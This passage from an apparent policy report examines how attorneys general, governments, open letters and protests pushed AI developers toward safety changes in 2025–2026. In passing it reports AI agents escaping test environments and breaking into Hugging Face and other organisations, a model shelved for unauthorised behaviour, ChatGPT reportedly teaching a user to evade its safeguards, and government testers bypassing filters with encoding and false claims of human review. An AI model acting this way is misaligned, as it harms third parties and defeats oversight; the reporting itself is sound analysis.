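| Non-profit controls the business | Yes | No | Approves safety decisions and appoints directors |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes | No | Partly, through the non-profit and the agreement |
| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. A company that opens with an extreme proposal can retreat from it and appear to have conceded a lot. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this on purpose, but its non-profit control still ended up weaker than before.

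The non-profit may also have less control in practice than its formal powers suggest. The two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, so most directors would be supervising themselves. Shareholders can vote by a two-thirds majority to remove up to a third of the business's directors in any year. The non-profit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed. Experts and advocates interviewed for San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* worried that the business could end up making the decisions.

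### How much did public campaigning help?

Although the negotiations were private, the dispute was public. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, whose members included former OpenAI employees, published an open letter asking the attorneys general to stop the plan. About two weeks later OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

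Critics also sent Bonta a legal petition. OpenAI (2025) answered it in a 15 May letter to him, which mentions earlier detailed discussions with his office. So OpenAI had to deal in private with objections others had raised in public, including some that Musk was pressing in court.

Jennings had started her review months before the open letter, so the attorneys general would probably have negotiated something without it. The campaign gave them arguments and made it riskier for them to accept a weak deal. Outsiders can't tell which terms they would have dropped without the campaign.

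California also wanted something unrelated to safety. According to Asianet Newsable, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, Altman privately assured Bonta that OpenAI would stay and expand in the state, and this was among the assurances that helped lead to the agreement. The agreement keeps the company's headquarters in California and requires 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a move. An official who negotiates over jobs and safety together may accept less of one to get more of the other, and the public sees only the final text.

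### Did OpenAI keep to the agreement?

Some evidence suggests that the Safety and Security Committee uses its power. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. He said it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows when or why these delays happened. The committee already had this authority in September 2024, so the delays may have come before the agreement.

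The coalition also found several gaps in September 2026. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board. There was no public sign that the non-profit had staff to oversee the business. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had also never publicly defined "safety and security", the phrase that determines when the directors must ignore profit.

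The arrangement had been in place for nine months when the Hugging Face attack tested it. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. The public doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes, or whether OpenAI mentioned them in the private meetings with Bonta's office.

This access does not seem to have stopped Bonta from acting. In September 2025, a month before he signed the agreement, he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its testing.

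### Government testing before release

Government testers have got faster results on narrower problems. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither can block a release, but both have expertise in security and weapons that a developer may lack, so the developer benefits from giving them access.

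In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the two institutes had found and what the companies had changed as a result. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and kept testing it after its July release. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

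The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5. OpenAI gave the institute materials that customers never see, including prototype safeguards and versions of the models that refuse fewer requests. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports on weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its software and enforcement policies and retrained some of its filters.

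The government testers got past Anthropic's safety filters by encoding harmful exchanges and by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful questions. Anthropic said the jailbreak led it to redesign the structure of its safeguards rather than just block that one method.

The testers needed confidential access to find these flaws. The companies also shared the testers' goal, since a hijacked agent is bad for business.

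The developers chose which successes to publish, though, and neither account describes a recommendation that the company rejected. Most of the fixes were also less disruptive than postponing a launch. If testers found a danger that would take six months to fix, their interests would conflict with the developer's, and the institutes could not force the developer to delay the launch.

### What Canada obtained after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

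Canada's government asked OpenAI for a change that the company had less reason to want. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot dead eight people, six of them children, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and staff reviewed it. The staff saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not tell the police. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this after the shooting.

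Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. They warned that they would legislate if the company did not improve its safety protocols quickly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*. Two days later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy sent the government a list of commitments (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI would set up a direct contact for Canadian police, direct people in distress to local services, and get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts. It had discovered after the shooting that the killer had used a second account.

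O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Users no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and OpenAI would have referred the banned account under the new criteria. But she said the company had begun refining the criteria several months earlier. Canada can therefore take credit for the police contact and the promise to keep improving the criteria, but not for everything in the letter.

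The government was not satisfied. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said he had seen no detailed plan for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. He spoke to Altman by video on 4 March. Afterwards, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), he said Altman had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and report any missed ones to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* adds that Altman's commitments closely matched those already in O'Leary's letter. The review was probably the most valuable new promise, but the public knew of it only from Solomon, and OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm it.

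Access to information followed a similar pattern. On 10 April Solomon said that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he said the institute was still working out exactly what it would get. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reports that he wanted to see the information before deciding whether to regulate. That gave OpenAI a reason to negotiate slowly, since each week of negotiation delayed the law that ministers had threatened.

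OpenAI later said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and promised regular reports from early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell whether referrals had risen. Two hundred referrals is about one for every 4.5 million weekly ChatGPT users.

More referrals are not necessarily better. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy, and compared them to asking Google to monitor people's emails. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, rejected the comparison because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. A referral might not have prevented this attack, since police already knew of the shooter's mental health problems and had removed guns from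 her home and later returned them.

Ottawa's approach was only partly quiet. Ministers met OpenAI behind closed doors, but they also summoned it publicly after a press report and threatened it with legislation. Under that pressure, they got commitments within two days. They had much less success getting the facts. In March, OpenAI had still not given the government the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. By late September, an American journalist had revealed some of them and reported that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist was still trying to get answers from the company.

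British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, claiming that a single call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents. In late October OpenAI asked a court to review that order, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. OpenAI may have a sound legal objection, but its challenge shows that investigators may have to wait for documents even when they have issued a binding order.

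### The Australian Medicare portal case

Quiet engagement cannot start until the outsider knows there is a problem. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia's government about an incident involving a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. That is roughly twice as long as California's SB 53 usually allows for incident reports, though the law does not entitle foreign governments to such reports.

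A company may have good reasons to wait a few days before warning the other party, since it may need to find out what happened and an early report can be wrong. Those reasons weaken over a month, particularly when the other party runs a health system and may need to check its own records. A confidential warning on the first day would have done OpenAI little harm and let both sides investigate in private. Instead, the matter later came before a parliamentary hearing.

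## When does collective public pressure get results?

A developer can put off one person who asks for a change in private, since nobody else knows about the request. Sixty legislators or a thousand researchers asking in public are harder to ignore. Some large campaigns have still changed nothing, while a few governments got xAI to restrict its chatbot within days.

### What numbers and publicity add

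Employees take less personal risk when they speak out in large groups. OpenAI could fire three safety researchers and carry on, but no lab could fire several hundred staff while racing its competitors. Someone who would never risk their job alone may therefore sign a letter with hundreds of colleagues.

Large numbers of signatures also show that other people share a concern. Outsiders can learn more from them when the signers know the subject and make up a large share of their group. In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed an open letter criticising the company's AI plans (Fortune, 2025), but they were fewer than one in a thousand of its roughly 1.53 million employees. By contrast, when AI lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, about one in ten Anthropic employees signed the letter on the first day.

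Publicity brings in people with more power, such as a legislator who can hold a hearing. It can also get an answer from a company that would rather stay out of the argument. In the summer of 2026, an open letter defended open-weight models, and Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later, according to Willison (2026), Anthropic published its own position and said it had never advocated banning such models.

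A petition does little if its signers have no leverage. More than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The major labs are still trying to build it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within five days. The employees had leverage because they could have emptied the company by leaving, and they used it against a board that said it could no longer trust Altman.

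### Why people wait for others to sign

Many people will sign a public letter only after others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

In a hypothetical lab of 100 researchers, the first will sign a letter even if nobody else has. The second needs to see one signature, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 end up signing. If the second researcher needed two signatures instead of one, the first would sign, nobody would go second, and the letter would stop at one name. The two groups hold almost identical opinions, so a failed letter is poor evidence that few people agree with it.

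An organiser can get around this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only once there are enough. Everyone in the cautious group is willing to appear on a list of 100, so the private list would reach 100.

The signers then have to trust the organiser with a list of the company's critics. IPTF, a privacy project on the Ethereum blockchain's website, gives a political example of the danger. When 2.4 million Venezuelans signed a petition in 2004 for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez, a member of the National Assembly published the list of signers months before the vote.

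Breuer (2024), in *SeCritMass*, designed a petition whose organiser cannot read the names early. It works like this:

1. The author publishes the text, a target of *n* signatures and, if wanted, an expiry date.
2. Several independent key holders create a secret decryption key, which is the sum of *n* fragments (*s* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ). No single holder knows any complete fragment.
3. When someone signs, separate validators confirm who the person is without learning which petition it is for. The key holders then publish the name in encrypted form, together with one fragment of the key.
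4. After *n* signatures, all the fragments are public. Anyone can add them up and read every name. With one fragment missing, nobody can read any.
5. If the petition expires first, the key holders delete the fragments they have left.

Breuer presents this as a proof of concept and lists several ways to attack it. A company could set up a fake petition to trap its critics. Fake signers could push the count past the target and expose the few real ones. If enough key holders colluded, they could decrypt the names early. Signers also cannot withdraw, so their names may be published even if they change their minds.

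The target number of signers is hard to choose. If it is 1,000 and only 900 people sign, nothing is published. In another version, each signer sets a personal minimum, such as 10 or 100 names, and the names are published once a group is large enough to meet every member's minimum.

The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" got a similar benefit in a simpler way. Employees passed the petition around before its launch, though Bloomberg found out and reported it (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Nobody had to be publicly first, and those who still felt exposed could sign anonymously. A copy of the first day's list has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 gave an employer but no name (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Five days later the total was 1,324, so most of the signers had joined by the end of the first day. It is not publicly known whether the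 organisers had set a minimum number.

### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. At the Seoul summit a year earlier, it had promised to be open about its testing and to disclose how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part. Two weeks after the release, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the gap.

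Google published a short model card about a month after the release. On 28 April it added a mention of external testers without naming them, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. Google did not name them in its further technical reports up to June either.

PauseAI's British branch had volunteers email their members of parliament. On 29 August it published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 63 politicians from more than ten parties. They came from the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and included a former defence secretary, Lord Browne. They accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" and asked it to:

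- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and outside testers involved with each model, and give the dates of their tests

The first demand dealt with an excuse. Google had called the model "experimental", although anyone on the internet could use it.

These demands were easy to meet, since Google only had to supply a definition, a timetable and some names. Outsiders could check all of it by reading what the company published. But the signatories were acting as individual politicians and had no power to punish a refusal. They could raise the matter in their legislatures, though that takes far more support than a letter does.

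Google does not appear to have publicly accepted the three demands. But when it launched Gemini 3 that November, it named the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and two other firms among those that had tested or assessed the model, which met part of the third demand within twelve weeks of the letter. The letter may have helped, but Google had also agreed that summer to follow the EU's code of practice, which gave it another reason to organise and document outside testing. The press deserves more of the credit for the original model card, which came out four months before the letter.

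### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by X's then owner, xAI, would edit a stranger's photograph to show her in a bikini or less clothing. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

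X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. The British government called this insulting to victims, saying that it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January.

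That same day, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised further safeguards.

The governments did not need a joint plan, because each one that acted made it easier for the next, and X faced losing users in several countries at once. The demand was also narrow, and hardly anyone was willing to defend the images. Because so many authorities acted in the same week, nobody can say which one mattered most.

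Anyone could type a request into Grok to test whether X had kept its promise. Reuters journalists did so in the following weeks and found the fix incomplete. Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even after the journalists told it that those people had not consented. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

### Hunger strikes and protests outside labs

In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to get the company to stop racing towards more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi started one outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi made a smaller request, asking Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to do the same.

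Trazzi stopped after about a week, Sheremet after 16 days and Reichstadter after 30. Neither company gave the strikers what they had asked for. Four months later, in January 2026, a journalist at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. This was close to what Trazzi had requested, but Hassabis said it in reply to a journalist, and Trazzi's request had not included the condition that countries pause too.

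Hassabis would have risked little by making the statement Trazzi wanted, because its condition was unlikely to be met. Checking the promise would have been much harder, since somebody would have had to decide which companies count as major, what counts as a frontier model, and whether each company had really stopped. Reichstadter's demand was clearer, but Anthropic would have had to give up its business to meet it.

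A hunger strike lets a very small group get attention and show that they are serious, but it puts little direct pressure on a company whose customers and staff do not join in. Campaigners are now trying to build a larger movement. In the first week of December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The group modeled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

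### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work.

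Those who signed were mostly insiders pressing an outside party, the reverse of the other cases. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces one count of the signatures from the first evening:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
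| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The wording made the letter easy to sign. As thezvi points out, the signatories asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the language "slightly vague" and quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause.

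The signers disagreed about what should come next, as The Decoder also noted. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposed any stop.

Anthropic endorsed the letter on the day it appeared, and OpenAI had done so by the next day. Neither endorsement should count as a victory over the company. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic had called in June for a way to coordinate a pause. The letter required nothing of them, and if the government acted on it, they would gain a way to slow down without losing ground to a rival. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously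 missing from the list.

The US government was a reasonable target, since the companies could not solve the problem alone, but a difficult one. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* called the petition a gesture that its signers "must know is futile", given how hostile the administration was to international cooperation. The drafters had tried to allow for that by describing their request as building on work already under way to monitor new models, wording that thezvi reads as a pitch to the White House. The administration had in fact just held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

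In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws used similar language in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged the labs to work together on pacing and said coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They described models going rogue as a "warning shot", so they may have been reacting more to the summer's break-ins than to the employees.

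The federal result is hard to judge because the request has no clear criterion for success. A research grant, a diplomatic meeting or a treaty could each count as support for an international effort. The White House accord that the companies signed in September is mostly about audits, so it does not settle whether the request was met. As of 4 December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law.

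### Which demands worked?

| | Gemini letter | Grok | Hunger strikes | "Pacing the Frontier" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pressed | 63 politicians | Several governments and regulators | Three people | More than 1,100 lab employees |
| Cost of agreeing | Low | Low to moderate | Very high, or low for a conditional promise | Low for the labs, unclear for the government |
| Could outsiders check? | Yes, by reading | Yes, by trying it | Hardly | Not without a definition of success |
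| Time to first response | Up to twelve weeks | Days | None during the strikes | About a day, from companies that already agreed |
| Result | Testers named at the next major launch | Restrictions, with gaps | No change in development | Endorsements, no law |

These results depended little on the number of people involved. A handful of governments achieved more in a week than a thousand employees did in four months, because the governments could close a market or impose a fine. Their demand was also easier to meet than slowing the whole industry.

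It also helped that outsiders could check what the companies did. When Google left out its testers' names, or Grok generated another image undressing a stranger, anyone could point to it, and the story stayed in the news without much effort from the campaigners. Reporters can't check a promise to support tools for pacing in the same way. Four well-known cases can't show how often public pressure succeeds, though, because letters that fail quickly seldom make the news.

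### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Campaigners disagree about whether a radical group makes its moderate allies look more reasonable or damages the whole cause. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change.

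Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, then rated how much they supported the moderate group. The description of the moderate group was always the same, but the researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims, such as far-reaching changes to society, and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, but not when it only had radical aims. The radical tactics made the moderates seem less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them more and therefore supported them more.

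In earlier experiments, published in 2020 as *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the groups that used them. The two results are compatible, since a radical group can lose supporters while a more moderate group in the same movement gains some.

A real protest also provides some evidence. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. A survey like this cannot rule out other causes as firmly as an experiment can.

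None of this research was about AI or measured what a company or government did afterwards. It also applies poorly to hunger strikes, which harm only the striker. The clearest lesson for AI campaigners may be that a demanding goal alone does not make other groups look moderate. On these results, Irreplaceable's call to halt all frontier development would not by itself win supporters for a group that wants audits. Violence would be a terrible way to seek the effect, since it would hurt people and give developers a good reason to treat every critic as a threat.

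### The costs of going public

Publicity can make a developer less willing to give in, because its executives would lose face. Elon Musk responded to criticism of Grok by accusing the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. But X restricted Grok within days, so an angry response does not always mean that a company will refuse to change. Anthropic did refuse when Pete Hegseth publicly threatened it, because he was asking it to drop two principles it had defended for years. Public pressure is more likely to backfire when a company has staked its reputation on what it is being asked to give up.

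Organisers can make it easier for a company to agree by not blaming it. "Pacing the Frontier" blamed no lab, which helped OpenAI endorse it a week after its own models had caused a scandal. The Gemini letter accused Google of breaking a promise, which was a fair reading of the record but made a friendly answer less likely.

A second objection is that public campaigns make safety a partisan issue, so that one party opposes safeguards because the other supports them. Lau and colleagues cite a November 2026 exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress and want to regulate AI, while President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

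However, the parties are not neatly divided on AI. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August were all Republicans, and some Republicans in Congress have introduced proposals to slow AI down. In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, too large a share to come from either party alone. Organisers can also recruit from several parties before they publish, as PauseAI UK did. The greater risk probably comes later, when legislators have to put their names to a particular bill.

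The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that a campaign that wants many signatures has a reason to ask for something vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the race towards superintelligence, went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause. He was glad it existed but thought it understated the danger. He argued that readers might take "emerging risks" to mean today's break-ins, while some signers meant human extinction. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

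thezvi agreed that Soares' version was better, and still supported the published one because the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. In his view the drafters got about as many important names as they could for what they said. The signatures also concealed how worried some people were. Jacob Coxon was on the first day's list, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic in protest.

Vagueness is less of a problem when a letter is only the first step. Once 1,100 people have shown that they share a worry, some of them can sign a narrower demand, such as a particular audit by a particular date. So far the employees have published no such follow-up as a group. A precise demand also does not always put people off. Sixty-three politicians backed the three specific requests in PauseAI UK's Gemini letter, probably because they could agree that Google should keep its word without agreeing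 on how dangerous AI is.

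## Have developers changed their conduct because of outside pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious in the second half of 2026, and each paused or delayed some training. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release and began asking for laws of a kind it had once resisted. Outsiders were pressing the companies throughout, but that alone doesn't show that the pressure worked. Showing that requires knowing whether conduct really changed, whether the pressure came first, and whether the company would have changed anyway. The last question is very hard to answer because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without pressure from the attorneys general.

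### Two studies that score developers' promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. A company got a point only if its own publications, not leaks or press reports, provided enough evidence by the end of 2024.

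The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The sixteen companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

A company that scores zero for protecting model weights does not necessarily protect them badly. It may keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves, or it may hardly train models. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything.

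A high score is also weak evidence that the White House changed a company's conduct. Some indicators, such as supporting education or advancing privacy, describe things a large technology company might do anyway. One of the researchers' searches also covered actions since the start of 2023, but the first companies did not sign until July. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of their commitments.

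In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the text of twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using a model that co-author Siméon Campos had helped develop. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, so a much better framework was already possible. The gap was widest on governance, which includes who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The best existing practices would score 75% on governance, but the median company scored 20%. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to say later that they broke a promise.

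Public scrutiny has not stopped some companies from weakening their safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some had done so over time without clearly explaining why. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

Like the watchdogs' scorecards, both studies measure what companies disclose or promise more than how safely they work. Neither compares a company's conduct before and after a particular campaign or legal threat, so neither can show what pressure achieved. Decisions with known dates that required a company to give something up are more useful for judging that.

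### Pauses and policy changes, July to December 2026

| Date | What the developer did | Its stated reason | Outside pressure at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late July | OpenAI paused some research use of its most capable models | The Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face's disclosure, questions from the press and industry |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run | Safeguards had to improve as models did | A letter from fifteen attorneys general |
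| 21 August and 9 September | OpenAI asked for stronger state and federal rules | A jump in AI capabilities | Alarm over several companies' break-ins, bills in California and Congress |
| About 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An agent had reached the internet | California's investigation, Florida's lawsuit |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | The same, plus Florida's request for a halt |
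| 30 November | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety | Calls for a slowdown, a new Congress keener on regulation |

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face attack it stopped running its most capable models in research tasks where they could execute code. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned run, although smaller training and testing continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

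The attorneys general wrote on 3 August, before the announcement, but OpenAI had already made its first pause by then. It also did not do what they asked, which was to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks. It mainly paused training. If OpenAI had been responding to the letter, its actions would probably have matched the request more closely.

OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to the attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow, requires safeguards during the development of models at that level. People who spent years pushing for such frameworks and for SB 53 may therefore have had more influence on the pause than anyone who wrote to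 OpenAI that month.

OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a wider tightening and not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had an obvious interest in saying so, because a pause looks better if people see it as foresight rather than damage control.

The best evidence that outsiders mattered is OpenAI's conduct before its agents hacked another company. It had warnings in May and early July but did not stop its tests for long in response. It paused them only after the hack, once the victim had published an account of it.

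The July attack was also far more serious than the earlier escapes, and OpenAI's own monitoring eventually raised an alert, so OpenAI might have paused even if Hugging Face had said nothing. Because the attack and the outside pressure came together, their effects cannot be cleanly separated.

### The September pause and the shelved model

In May, agents reaching the internet had not led to a general halt. By September OpenAI was willing to pause training of its most capable models over a much smaller failure, a research model's limited access to the internet. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI's conduct changed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that training resumed 11 days after the pause began.

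Florida's request that a court halt model development can't have caused OpenAI's pause. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September, about five days before the company announced it and eight days before Florida made its request.

Earlier pressure may have contributed. California was already investigating, and another escape that turned into an attack would have severely weakened OpenAI's defence. Not For Private Gain argued that month that OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general covered these decisions, including how quickly to resume testing after an incident. But engineers who had watched a small escape grow into the Hugging Face attack had good reason to stop the next one early, even without legal pressure.

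OpenAI later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company also complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes this to safety concerns raised by the company's own researchers, so internal pressure is the best-supported explanation. Outside pressure could still have given managers another reason to listen to them. OpenAI was under investigation because its agents had broken out of tests, and releasing a model after its own researchers had warned about unauthorised behaviour would have been a large legal risk.

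The decision didn't keep OpenAI from releasing better models for long. By late 2026 outside testers were already publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments in August, after reviewing 141,000 test runs and finding that its models had broken into three organisations. KTVU says Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. The break-ins are probably enough to explain the pause, but the disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so the scandal at its rival may have prompted Anthropic to check its records.

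Its longer delay in November had no such trigger. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei said Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no specific security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic postponed the start of training, though some reports call this a delayed release. Its existing models stayed on sale, so the delay cost it little revenue at first.

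Anthropic had several outside reasons to delay training its latest model. Amodei had been asking the industry to slow down since September. Then METR, which Anthropic had invited to review internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This left Amodei open to charges of hypocrisy, since he was calling for a slowdown while his own company sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that the delay came just weeks after METR's finding.

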